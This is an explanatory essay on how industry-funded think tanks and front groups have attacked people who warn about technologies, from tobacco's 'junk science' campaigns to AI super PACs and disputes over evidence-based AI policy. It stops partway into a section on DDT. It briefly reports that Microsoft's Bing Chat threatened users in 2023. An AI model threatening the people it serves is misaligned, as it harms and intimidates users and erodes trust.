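# How industry-funded think tanks have portrayed people who warn about technology, from tobacco to AI

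## What think tanks, front groups and frames are

Think tanks are non-profit organisations that produce research and argument meant to influence public policy. Some are funded by endowments or government contracts. Industry-funded think tanks get anywhere from a small share to all of their income from companies, company owners or trade bodies. Since the 1950s, when studies began to link cigarettes to lung cancer, companies facing regulation have paid think tanks and similar groups to respond to risk advocates. A risk advocate is a person or group that publicly warns of harm from a technology and asks for limits on it, such as a doctor who campaigns against smoking or a computer scientist who wants licences for the most powerful AI systems. Similar disputes followed over chemicals, genetically modified crops and internet policy. In the current dispute over AI, companies and investors are spending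 heavily on both sides.

### Who speaks for an industry

Tobacco Tactics' *Think Tanks*, a list maintained by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath, covers dozens of groups that have sided with cigarette companies, and notes that none of them broke the law. One is TechFreedom, a US technology think tank that favours minimal regulation. It has taken money from Altria, the parent of the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, and has lobbied Congress on the benefits of e-cigarettes. The list does not give Altria's share of TechFreedom's budget. The Tax Foundation disclosed that companies supplied just under a third of its $5.3 million income in 2017, but did not name them. The Thomas Jefferson Institute in Virginia was more open, naming its sponsor, Altria, on the front page of a 2019 study of cigarette taxes.

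A front group presents itself as independent and does not make plain which interest created or directs it. For example, the four largest international cigarette companies launched the Digital Coding and Tracking Association in 2013, and it promoted their own technology for tracing cigarette packs, often without mentioning whose technology it was. Taking industry money does not by itself make a think tank a front group. Americans for Tax Reform has taken money from Altria and opposes tobacco taxes, but it also opposes every other tax increase.

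Trade associations speak openly for the firms in an industry, as the Tobacco Institute did for US cigarette makers. Public relations firms are paid to advise clients on what to say and who should say it. Hill & Knowlton took on the leading US cigarette makers as clients in December 1953, and early in 1954 the cigarette makers set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. That body promoted the industry's goals for more than 40 years, according to *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019), a chapter published by an Australian cancer charity.

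A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it gives nothing directly to candidates or parties and reports its donors. The biggest AI example is Leading the Future, which supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given the group $25 million by 31 March 2026, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million.

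A 501(c)(4) group, named after a paragraph of the US tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and need not publish its donors, which is why critics speak of "dark money". Leading the Future has a 501(c)(4) offshoot, Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as a means of advertising for federal rather than state rules. Public First Action, which advocates for AI safety, is also a 501(c)(4). It has links to three super PACs and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

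Some organizations fit none of these types. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World started in 2017 with a budget of $80 million a year, all from Philip Morris International, and described itself as free of any third party's control. Outsiders knew who funded it, so "front group" is a poor fit, but "independent" is hardly better because its only donor sells cigarettes.

### Frames, templates and charges

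A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. Leading the Future says it will back candidates who support a "national regulatory framework for AI". The news site NOTUS calls that phrase a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. Both descriptions refer to preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Each steers readers toward a policy, because the first presents the problem as fifty sets of rules that should be replaced by one, while the second presents it as Congress preventing states from acting.

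A frame becomes a rhetorical template when speakers reuse it with little change against different advocates and in different industries. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which favours regulating AI, includes a quiz in which readers guess which quotations come from recent commentary on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. Familiar wording is weak evidence of dishonesty, because "We do not know enough yet", which was dishonest coming from a cigarette company in 1970, can be accurate about a new technology.

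*Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023), a study of the tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling industries, separates arguments about a policy from charges against the people who support it. The first group includes claims that the policy is illegal, unnecessary or bound to fail. The second includes claims that scientists are incompetent or untrustworthy, and that campaigners are ideologues or fanatics who want to run other people's lives. Such charges work by making it seem unnecessary to test what these people say about the policy, which anyone could do without knowing who said it.

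Such charges can still be fair. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes one against an article on AI policy, reporting that five of that article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The charge is factual, and readers had a right to know about the ties. The ties are a reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't affect whether its argument is sound.

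From tobacco to AI, five charges recur against people who warn about risks. The first is that their evidence is junk science, a label that The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a group funded by Philip Morris, took up in the early 1990s. The second is that caution causes deaths by keeping useful products from people who need them. The other three are that those who give the warnings fear progress, that they are zealots, and that they are paid to raise alarm. The charge about deaths begins as an argument about policy, often a serious one, but becomes personal when the speaker holds the person who gave the warning responsible for the deaths.

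### The Policy Dystopia Model

Research on tobacco gives the fullest description of how one industry combines such arguments with action. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) draws on 65 papers from two earlier systematic reviews, which covered tobacco taxes (45 papers) and marketing rules (24), with four papers in both. Ulucanlar broke the papers into their smallest meaningful ideas and tagged each one as an argument or a technique. The team then grouped the tags into families, starting with the tax papers and revising the families as they added the marketing papers.

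Together, the arguments amount to a prediction that the new rule will damage society, hence "dystopia". Companies exaggerate the harm and claim it will be widespread, predicting that shops will lose trade, the treasury will lose revenue, smugglers will prosper and smokers will become a persecuted minority. They play down or deny the benefits, arguing that the evidence is inconclusive, that the rule will not work, or that voluntary codes are already enough. They say little about their own lost profits. They also choose different messengers for different arguments, such as economists, police officers and worried citizens. Philip Morris planned in 1989 to talk in "a variety of voices".

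Companies use the action-based strategies to get these arguments to decision-makers. They recruit or invent allies, produce and spread favourable information, and gain access to legislatures and government committees. They support these efforts with litigation and involvement in cigarette smuggling, which supplies "evidence" that taxes cause smuggling. Attacks on advocates' reputations are classed as information management, and the literature covers them less than one might expect. Ulucanlar and colleagues cite eight papers for attempts to discredit health advocates and 25 for concealing the industry's links to information. Because these are counts of papers, most of them about taxes, they are weak evidence of how often the attacks happened.

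A company can use all this to pursue six outcomes. The best one for the company is defeating the proposal, and it seeks the other five when it can't do that or when the rule already exists.

| Outcome sought | A case from the 2016 study |
|---|---|
| Defeat | Uzbekistan dropped a planned tobacco law for a voluntary advertising code after British American Tobacco intervened (1994) |
| Delay | Companies invoked trade agreements and held up large health warnings in Canada by 11 months (1993) |
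| Weakening | Malaysia watered down its first comprehensive tobacco law after industry lobbying (1994) |
| Foreclosing | US state laws stopped local governments from passing stronger rules (1980s and 1990s) |
| Overturning | Lebanon suspended an advertising ban after Philip Morris lobbied ministers (1980) |
| Avoidance | Companies got round Malaysia's advertising ban by using cigarette brand slogans and colours for fashion and music businesses (1982) |

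The authors work in tobacco control, and they started by rejecting the view, common in business scholarship, that corporate lobbying is an honest exchange of information between firms and governments. Their material is weighted towards rich countries, and some of it goes back to the 1970s. They thought the model would probably fit other industries but left others to confirm this. It has mostly held up, with exceptions. According to the 2023 study, the alcohol industry's campaign on road safety did not predict catastrophe, and companies backed education programmes that did little to reduce their sales. Hagenaars and Mackenbach (2025), in *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?*, argue that the 2023 version helps to explain why health policies stall but needs other theories to explain why some get through.

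### Hirschman's three arguments against reform

The economist Albert O. Hirschman had classified the arguments themselves a generation earlier, without regard to who paid for them. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman (1988) observed that opponents of reform usually endorse its goal and criticize the means. They argue that the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want (the perversity thesis), change nothing that matters (the futility thesis), or endanger an earlier, hard-won gain (the jeopardy thesis).

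Opponents of plain packaging, a rule that strips logos and brand colours from cigarette packs, used all three arguments. Tobacco companies argued perversity when they said that plain packs would become "forbidden fruit" for the young, and that firms with only price left to compete on would sell cigarettes more cheaply. Either effect would increase smoking. They also argued futility, saying that the rule would not work. The chief US negotiator of the North American Free Trade Agreement, whom two tobacco companies had retained, argued jeopardy, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that plain packs would be an "unlawful expropriation" of trademarks and would bring huge compensation claims.

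In the Policy Dystopia Model, the forbidden-fruit argument counts as an invented cost to public health, "will not work" as a denied benefit, and the trade lawyer's trademark argument as a legal cost. The model can also be used to record that the lawyer was working for a client, which Hirschman's scheme has no place for. Hirschman's scheme is better for exposing contradictions. Plain packs cannot both leave smoking unchanged (futility) and increase it (perversity), and Hirschman remarked that this is why the two arguments usually come from different critics.

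Neither scheme can show whether an argument is true. One standard objection to plain packs was that the studies supporting them measured predicted behaviour, not actual behaviour. That was a fair point until Australia introduced the packs in 2012 and researchers could measure actual behaviour. The dispute continued even then. Freeman and colleagues recount that industry-funded researchers found no effect on smoking and that public health experts heavily criticised that work. More generally, *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) sensibly concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three theses, but that they are often speculation.

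Hirschman conceded that anyone out of power can use the perversity and futility arguments. A review in the magazine Chronicles picks out from his book a stock argument that reformers use, the "imminent danger" argument, which holds that only reform can avert disaster. Many warnings about technology take this form, and it needs evidence as much as the three arguments against reform do. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (2015), by the political theorist Richard Shorten, points out a larger gap in Hirschman's account, which deals only with reasoning and leaves out two older means of persuasion, the appeal to emotion and the appeal to the speaker's character. Charges against advocates mostly reverse the appeal to character by attacking the character of the other side's speaker.

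### How outsiders know

Most of the detailed evidence about tobacco comes from US lawsuits, which forced the industry to release more than 14 million internal documents. By 2016, researchers had based over 800 publications on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which treats tobacco as a lesson for AI, also credits litigation with revealing what the companies knew. The documents show what executives wrote to each other when they expected no one else to read it. No other kind of source does this nearly as well. But such archives contain only what lawyers thought to request, and they leave out arrangements that nobody wrote down.

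Tax returns reveal much less about donors. US non-profits file an annual return that anyone can read, but they generally need not make donors' names public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Private foundations and political organisations are the exceptions. Under a 2020 rule, 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations no longer have to give the names even to the tax agency, though they must keep them in case of an examination (Inside Political Law, a law-firm blog, 2020). Americans for Prosperity (2019), a 501(c)(4) group, supported the change, arguing that the agency did not need the names and that collecting them raised constitutional concerns. Those concerns have a precedent from 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members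 had good reason to fear exposure.

Asking directly may not reveal a think tank's funders either. When Australian journalists asked whether tobacco companies funded the Institute of Public Affairs, the think tank replied that it did not disclose its members but that they were free to identify themselves. British American Tobacco called any such arrangement "commercial in confidence". Only Imperial Tobacco answered plainly, saying it did not fund the institute.

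Public-records laws give access to the letters and emails of government bodies and, in many US states, of professors at public universities, but they do not cover private think tanks. Companies can use these laws too, and Ulucanlar and colleagues list freedom-of-information requests among the ways industries wear down researchers. Leaks sometimes expose documents that these laws do not cover, though someone else has chosen which ones to release. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco.

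Some of the material is public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) analyses public comments on US AI rules and finds that civil society organisations cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used a public advertising archive to review more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

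For AI, the most detailed records are election reports. Using them, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. A super PAC must name its donors, but the original source of the money may remain hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. Spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In April 2026 Leading the Future's network said it had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but filings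 through the end of March show about $75.5 million for the super PAC itself. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, whose income the tracking site Citation Needed lists as undisclosed.

Tobacco is the best documented case because courts opened the companies' files and researchers have had decades to read them. No court has opened comparable files on AI companies' dealings with think tanks, and the first big AI super PAC dates only from August 2025. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance law, counts over $180 million from AI companies and investors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms. Election reports don't include grants to think tanks or the private discussions that would show whether a company believes what its allies say in public. Historians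 can often compare tobacco companies' private discussions with their allies' public statements, but for AI they mostly have only the public statements.

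## The charge that the evidence is junk science

Calling a finding "junk science" means claiming that it falls so far below scientific standards that policymakers should ignore it. Some findings deserve the label, but a company can apply it just as easily to sound research, and newspaper readers have little chance of telling the difference. Manufactured doubt deliberately makes evidence look weaker or more disputed than the sponsor knows it to be. An honest dissenter may make the same criticisms of the same evidence, and may even take money from the same company.

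An honest charge of junk science differs from a dishonest one mainly in what the sponsor knew, which usually only internal documents reveal. Two signs of dishonesty can appear sooner. Critics who demand near-certainty from studies that hurt the sponsor, but accept much less from studies that help it, are probably not defending science. A sponsor that hides its name is also suspect. Neither sign is conclusive, since honest scientists are sometimes inconsistent and a dishonest company can fund research openly.

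A sponsor can also create doubt by promoting sincere opinions. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review, the public relations executive John Hill convinced cigarette company chiefs in the 1950s that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Part of the plan was to publicize the views of scientists who already doubted that smoking caused disease, some of whom were surely sincere.

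### How Philip Morris built a coalition

Secondhand smoke posed a new threat to the tobacco industry because the people breathing it had not chosen to smoke. *Junk Science*, by the campaign group Non-Smokers' Rights Association, recounts that in 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm working for the industry, recommended "developing and widely publicizing" medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Roper had settled on the conclusion before anyone did the research. Ten years later Philip Morris drew up a "Whitecoat Project", in which scientists and contract laboratories would produce useful findings, with a law firm acting as intermediary between them and the company. One of its stated goals was to "restore social acceptability of smoking", according to Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*. Both are longstanding critics of the public relations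 industry, but they quote the company's own papers at length.

On 7 January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a report that classed secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Congress had authorised the research in a 1986 law that barred the EPA from regulating indoor air, so the report itself imposed no restrictions. But the federal agency that manages government vehicles cited it when banning smoking in them. *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation* (2002), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, gives this history.

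Philip Morris reacted within weeks. In February 1993 Ellen Merlo, a senior vice president, wrote to the chief executive that "our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". She also wanted to keep states, cities and businesses from banning smoking. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate disinformation, reproduces this and other memos in its profile *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)*. The company hired APCO Associates, a public relations firm, which warned that people from the industry would not always be credible. APCO proposed a national coalition against "junk science" and asked for $150,000 in fees and $75,000 for the coalition's own costs. By May the coalition was called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, or TASSC.

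Tobacco was a poor cause to build a coalition on. A Philip Morris strategy paper described the EPA's credibility as "defeatable", but only if the company brought together all the agency's enemies. APCO therefore set out to link secondhand smoke with more respectable products and to recruit from the chemical, farming, biotechnology and food additive industries. TASSC eventually won support from executives at 3M, Dow Chemical, Exxon, General Motors and Procter & Gamble. Its June 1993 list of supporters also included academics, a Florida seafood firm and a New Mexico recording studio. Many supporters had their own complaints about regulators and may not have known who had started the group.

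APCO chose smaller cities over Washington and New York for the launch, explaining that this would "avoid cynical reporters from major media". The budget allowed $5,000 a month for the coalition's spokesman, Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico. Carruthers toured San Diego, Dallas and Denver that December with press releases about asbestos, dioxin and radon. When a Denver radio station asked who was paying, he replied that the group did not want to be "caught being a crusader for a single industry". Philip Morris had drafted an answer for anyone who asked whether TASSC was its front group. The answer began "No, not at all" and described the company as one contributor among many. Rampton and Stauber put Philip Morris's 1994 budget for TASSC at $880,000.

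Steven Milloy became the coalition's best-known voice. In 1992 he worked for a Washington lobbying firm that Philip Morris called its "primary contact" on secondhand smoke. He then started the Junk Science Home Page, a website that attacked environmentalists, public health officials and food safety regulators daily. He became TASSC's executive director in March 1997, and the press release announcing his appointment left out the tobacco work. Milloy dismissed the EPA's report as "a joke" and suggested that one researcher who had linked secondhand smoke to cancer must be blackmailing journal editors.

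In 1998, TASSC's website defined junk science as bad science used by injury lawyers, the "food police", "environmental Chicken Littles", power-drunk regulators, ambitious scientists and businesses attacking their competitors. The definition lists people with bad motives but gives readers no way to tell whether a particular study is sound. Edward Herman, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 258 newspaper articles from 1996 to 1998 that used the term. In 62 percent, it referred to arguments by environmentalists, other critics of companies or lawyers suing them, and in 8 percent to science that companies had manipulated. Herman's count can't establish how many of these accusations were fair.

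TASSC plainly fails on disclosure. Its founder, Philip Morris, denied until 1999 that smoking causes cancer, while its lawyers and advisers had been planning a retreat from that position since the 1970s, according to *Tobacco's Secondhand Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate public relations. The best evidence of what the company knew about secondhand smoke came in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the US government's racketeering case against the cigarette makers that they had publicly denied hazards they acknowledged internally.

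### Rewriting the standard of proof

Philip Morris also tried to change what would count as proof. Elisa Ong, then a medical student, and Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, traced this effort through the company's files. Their university's summary of the study, UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), describes how Philip Morris took up a set of "Good Epidemiology Practices" that a chemical industry association had proposed. Between 1994 and 2000, seminars in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China promoted such standards. The seminars appeared independent, but Ong and Glantz found that all of them were connected to Philip Morris.

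Much of what is called good epidemiology is uncontroversial, and Ong and Glantz agreed that research should be rigorous, but they objected to the threshold Philip Morris wanted for relative risk. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so a relative risk of 1.2 means that exposed people get the disease 20 percent more often. Philip Morris wanted regulators to disregard relative risks below a fixed level, set above the figure that researchers had found for secondhand smoke.

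Small relative risks do call for caution. If people who live with smokers also eat worse, or if some people counted as non-smokers used to smoke, those differences alone could produce a relative risk of 1.2. Researchers deal with this by measuring diet, checking smoking histories and comparing studies with different weaknesses. A fixed threshold makes that work pointless, because it would exclude a real increase of 20 percent however many good studies confirmed it. When much of a population breathes the smoke, such an increase means many deaths.

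Ong and Glantz found that Philip Morris's campaign aimed chiefly to undermine a large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, was then running. The company had therefore chosen its standard of proof in anticipation of results it expected to dislike. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* reports that the attempt to write such criteria into European rules failed. Glantz was a leading opponent of the industry, and the National Cancer Institute helped to pay for his and Ong's study, but its evidence comes from Philip Morris's own documents.

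### The Merchants of Doubt thesis

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this history famous in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which argues that the same method, and in several cases the same people, held back action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. The book focuses on a handful of eminent American physicists, among them Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, who had built careers during the Cold War and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. In its account, industries promoted these men for financial reasons, but much of what the men did came from conviction. They could delay a rule without winning the scientific argument, as long as it seemed unsettled.

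TASSC's history fits the thesis well. Seitz sat on its advisory board. In 1998 Milloy contributed to a plan, organised by the American Petroleum Institute, that defined "victory" as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The "junk science" label also remained in use in the tobacco business. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) found that an organisation funded by the Philip Morris-backed foundation had described concerns about e-cigarettes as "a fear-driven crusade" of "lies and junk science".

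A serious objection to Oreskes and Conway's book is that the warnings in its central cases proved right. Without false alarms for comparison, readers can't learn from it how often sceptics of a new risk are honest or correct. The evidence is also lopsided. The European Environment Agency, in a chapter on secondhand smoke, suggests that industry may dominate the known examples partly because documents have exposed its activities, though it adds that companies can also better afford such campaigns. Oreskes and Conway show convincingly how people manufactured doubt in the disputes they studied, but their book is a much weaker guide to whether the next person who asks for more evidence is doing the same.

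Some scientists say that this confusion has harmed them. Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, describes a journal's call for papers on political threats to epidemiology. The editors expected complaints about industry and government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists. Phillips added a complaint of his own, so he was not neutral, and submissions to one journal don't show how common attacks by activists are. He accused activists of turning epidemiology into "junk science". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids has used the same term for research that the tobacco industry funds.

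### What a judge found wrong with the EPA's report

The EPA's report on secondhand smoke is the hardest case, because a dishonest campaign attacked it and some of the criticism was right. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and several tobacco trade groups sued the agency in June 1993. A Reynolds executive told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the EPA had "put politics over science". The companies alleged that it had "cherry-picked" data and ignored important chemical analyses, according to the court's summary (vLex, 1994). An article that year in the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Milloy was later an adjunct scholar, made much the same accusation in similar words. But many independent scientists were also raising the objection at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

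In July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, ruled largely for the companies and vacated the report's first six chapters. ELR's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), a law reporter's summary, lists his grounds. The EPA had not set up an advisory group that included industry, though the 1986 law required it to consult one. It had left out nearly half of the available studies without properly explaining why. In Osteen's view, it had also publicly committed itself to a conclusion before the research began, and changed its method when the usual one did not produce a statistically significant result.

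The EPA changed the confidence interval it used, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Epidemiologists commonly use a 95 percent interval, and they call a link statistically significant if the whole range lies above a relative risk of 1, which means no effect. The EPA switched to a 90 percent interval, which is narrower. Under the usual approximation, an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors above "no effect" to pass at 95 percent, but only 1.645 at 90 percent, so an estimate 1.8 standard errors above would pass only at 90 percent. If secondhand smoke were harmless, the chance of wrongly finding harm would rise from 2.5 to 5 percent.

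SourceWatch's *Risk Assessment* defends the 90 percent interval on the grounds that it corresponds to a one-tailed test, which checks only whether smoke raises the risk of cancer. The 95 percent version also allows for the possibility that breathing smoke protects people from lung cancer, which hardly anyone believed. That is a good reason to choose a one-tailed test at the start, but not to switch to one later without explanation. According to Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a lawyer's blog critical of the EPA, the companies complained that the agency had made just such a switch. The critics were right on this point, because a researcher who can pick the test after seeing the data can often get the answer they want.

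The critics then claimed more than the evidence supported. The Cato Institute's *Second Hand Smoke Charade* complained that the EPA had omitted two recent American studies which, it said, had "determined" that passive smoking was not a statistically significant risk. A study that finds no significant effect does not rule one out, because it may have been too small to detect a 20 percent increase in risk. The EPA's bad procedure was a reason to redo the analysis, but it did not show whether secondhand smoke was safe.

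Osteen's ruling did not directly affect any smoking ban, though tobacco executives said they would use it to lobby against new bans and loosen existing ones, according to CNNfn's *Tobacco scores court win* (1998). Four years later, in December 2002, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw the case out because the report had no legal force and courts therefore had no power to review it. The judges reasoned that if pressure on third parties were enough, companies could sue over almost anything an agency published. Osteen's ruling no longer stood as law, but the appeal did not clear the EPA's methods, because the judges did not rule on the science. They also remarked that the EPA had never explained why it kept the tobacco industry off its advisory committee. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief for the companies, regretted in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative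 Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* that businesses could not challenge a finding that might badly damage them.

The courts did not settle whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, but later research did. By 2003 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the US Surgeon General and the National Cancer Institute had all found that it does. The EPA's conclusion was therefore right, although the agency could not fully defend its method. The Surgeon General's 2006 report estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent. Legg and colleagues call the evidence of harm overwhelming and add that smoke-free laws have since improved health.

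Dissent continued, most prominently in a 2003 British Medical Journal paper by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed to the paper's tobacco industry funding and to the many studies on the other side. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), Kabat writes that a "moral crusade" overshadowed the science. Enstrom, in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, cites two sociologists who documented efforts to keep such claims from being heard. Both men have an obvious interest in this version. But opponents could have answered the paper by pointing to the rest of the evidence, which heavily outweighed it, without treating Enstrom and Kabat as part of Philip Morris's campaign.

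### The demand for evidence before AI rules

Critics of AI regulation complain more often that evidence is missing than that it is junk, and they ask for "evidence-based" policy. Governor Gavin Newsom also called for such policy in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, urged lawmakers to wait until they understood AI's "marginal risks", meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI, and its two founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

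Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, three AI researchers, argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can contribute to delay, whatever the intentions behind them. They point out that companies control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Governments may therefore wait a long time for evidence that nobody is obliged to produce.

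The three researchers then distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by barring them from deploying a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and his co-authors accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, and counted only one as fully in place in the United States in February 2025. They add that companies with no duty to document dangers have good reason not to, since lawyers warn them that putting concerns in writing can make them lose lawsuits.

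S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." Green knew the tactic from inside the industry, but "always" goes too far, since people can honestly make the same demand when a technology is new.

Those who want evidence first have a better case than the comparison suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If speculative estimates were enough, a government could justify almost any restriction and could not tell whether it did more good than harm. Without evidence, governments can also regulate the wrong thing. Many proposals apply to models trained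 with more than a set amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues concede can be a poor proxy for danger.

Some evidence-first proposals call for more than waiting. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen academics, reserves its high standard of proof for "highly committal" policies. It also calls for incident reporting, monitoring and more research on risks. Casper and his co-authors reply that the article gives regulators no particular role in this and that its milestones are so vague that existing work arguably meets them. As for the undisclosed company ties, the article's website now acknowledges that several authors have unlisted affiliations but doesn't specify them.

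The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence. Opponents worry about paperwork and about disclosure rules leading to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded lawmakers. The first answer is weaker for small companies that have promised nothing, although a threshold based on cost or computing power would exempt most small companies. An AI company's position is harder to defend if it asks for more evidence while opposing any duty to report serious incidents, because it could supply that information itself.

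## The charge that caution costs lives

Critics who call a finding junk science deny that a product does much harm. Someone who accepts the harm can still oppose limits by pointing to the people who will die without the product. This is often the better argument, since insecticides, vaccines and medicines do save lives and rules do hold them up. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The technology saves lives, or soon will.
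2. Limits delay it or keep it from people who need it.
3. A death that the technology would have prevented counts as much as a death that it causes.
4. Those who campaign for limits and win them share responsibility for the deaths that follow.

It is hard to deny that a death from the lack of a technology counts as much as a death caused by one. Parents whose child dies of malaria have lost as much as parents whose child dies of insecticide poisoning. Whether a technology saves lives and how much limits delay it are factual questions, and answering them requires estimating what would have happened without the limits. Campaigns often get this estimate wrong by blaming every death from a disease on the absence of one product.

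Causing a delay does not by itself make someone responsible for the harm that follows. An advocate who gave a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong is less to blame than one who kept repeating it after researchers had refuted it. The governments that adopted the limits are responsible too. Anyone who blames advocates merely for causing a delay would also have to blame a company that priced a medicine beyond the reach of the poor or dropped it as unprofitable.

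### The case against the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify limits before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known version is a mild one in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe.

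Free-market think tanks object that the precautionary principle guards against only one kind of mistake. Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, made this case against the US drug regulator in *Deadly Overcaution* (1990). An official who approves a dangerous drug faces identifiable victims and angry members of Congress. If the official delays a good drug, the people who die without it and their families rarely learn that it could have saved them. Even conscientious officials therefore have a personal reason to delay too long.

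Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who runs a think tank that ranks policies by cost and benefit, is more moderate. Lomborg (2013) accepts that regulating products to protect public health is a good idea, but wants governments to weigh each rule against what people lose by going without the product. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle defeats itself. A government that refused to take any action with a risk of serious harm could neither spray an insecticide in malarial villages nor ban it.

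Defenders of precaution can reply that the Rio version avoids this problem because it asks for cost-effective measures, which allows regulators to consider the harm done by waiting. They can also argue that the company selling a product should bear the burden of proof, since it usually knows the most about the product and gains the most from it. Finally, a regulator can approve a delayed product next year, but nobody can recall a chemical that has spread through rivers and body fat. This last argument is a good one, but it leaves out the people who die waiting for the product. The think tanks are right to insist on counting those deaths, and precaution is much harder to attack when it does count them.

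### The chemical industry's answer to *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson, an American biologist and bestselling science writer, argued in *Silent Spring* (1962) that overuse of pesticides such as DDT endangered wildlife and human health and would breed insects that the pesticides could no longer kill. Quiggin (2004), in *The facts on DDT*, quotes Carson's statement that "no responsible person contends that insect-borne disease should be ignored". She objected to fighting disease by "methods that are rapidly making it worse".

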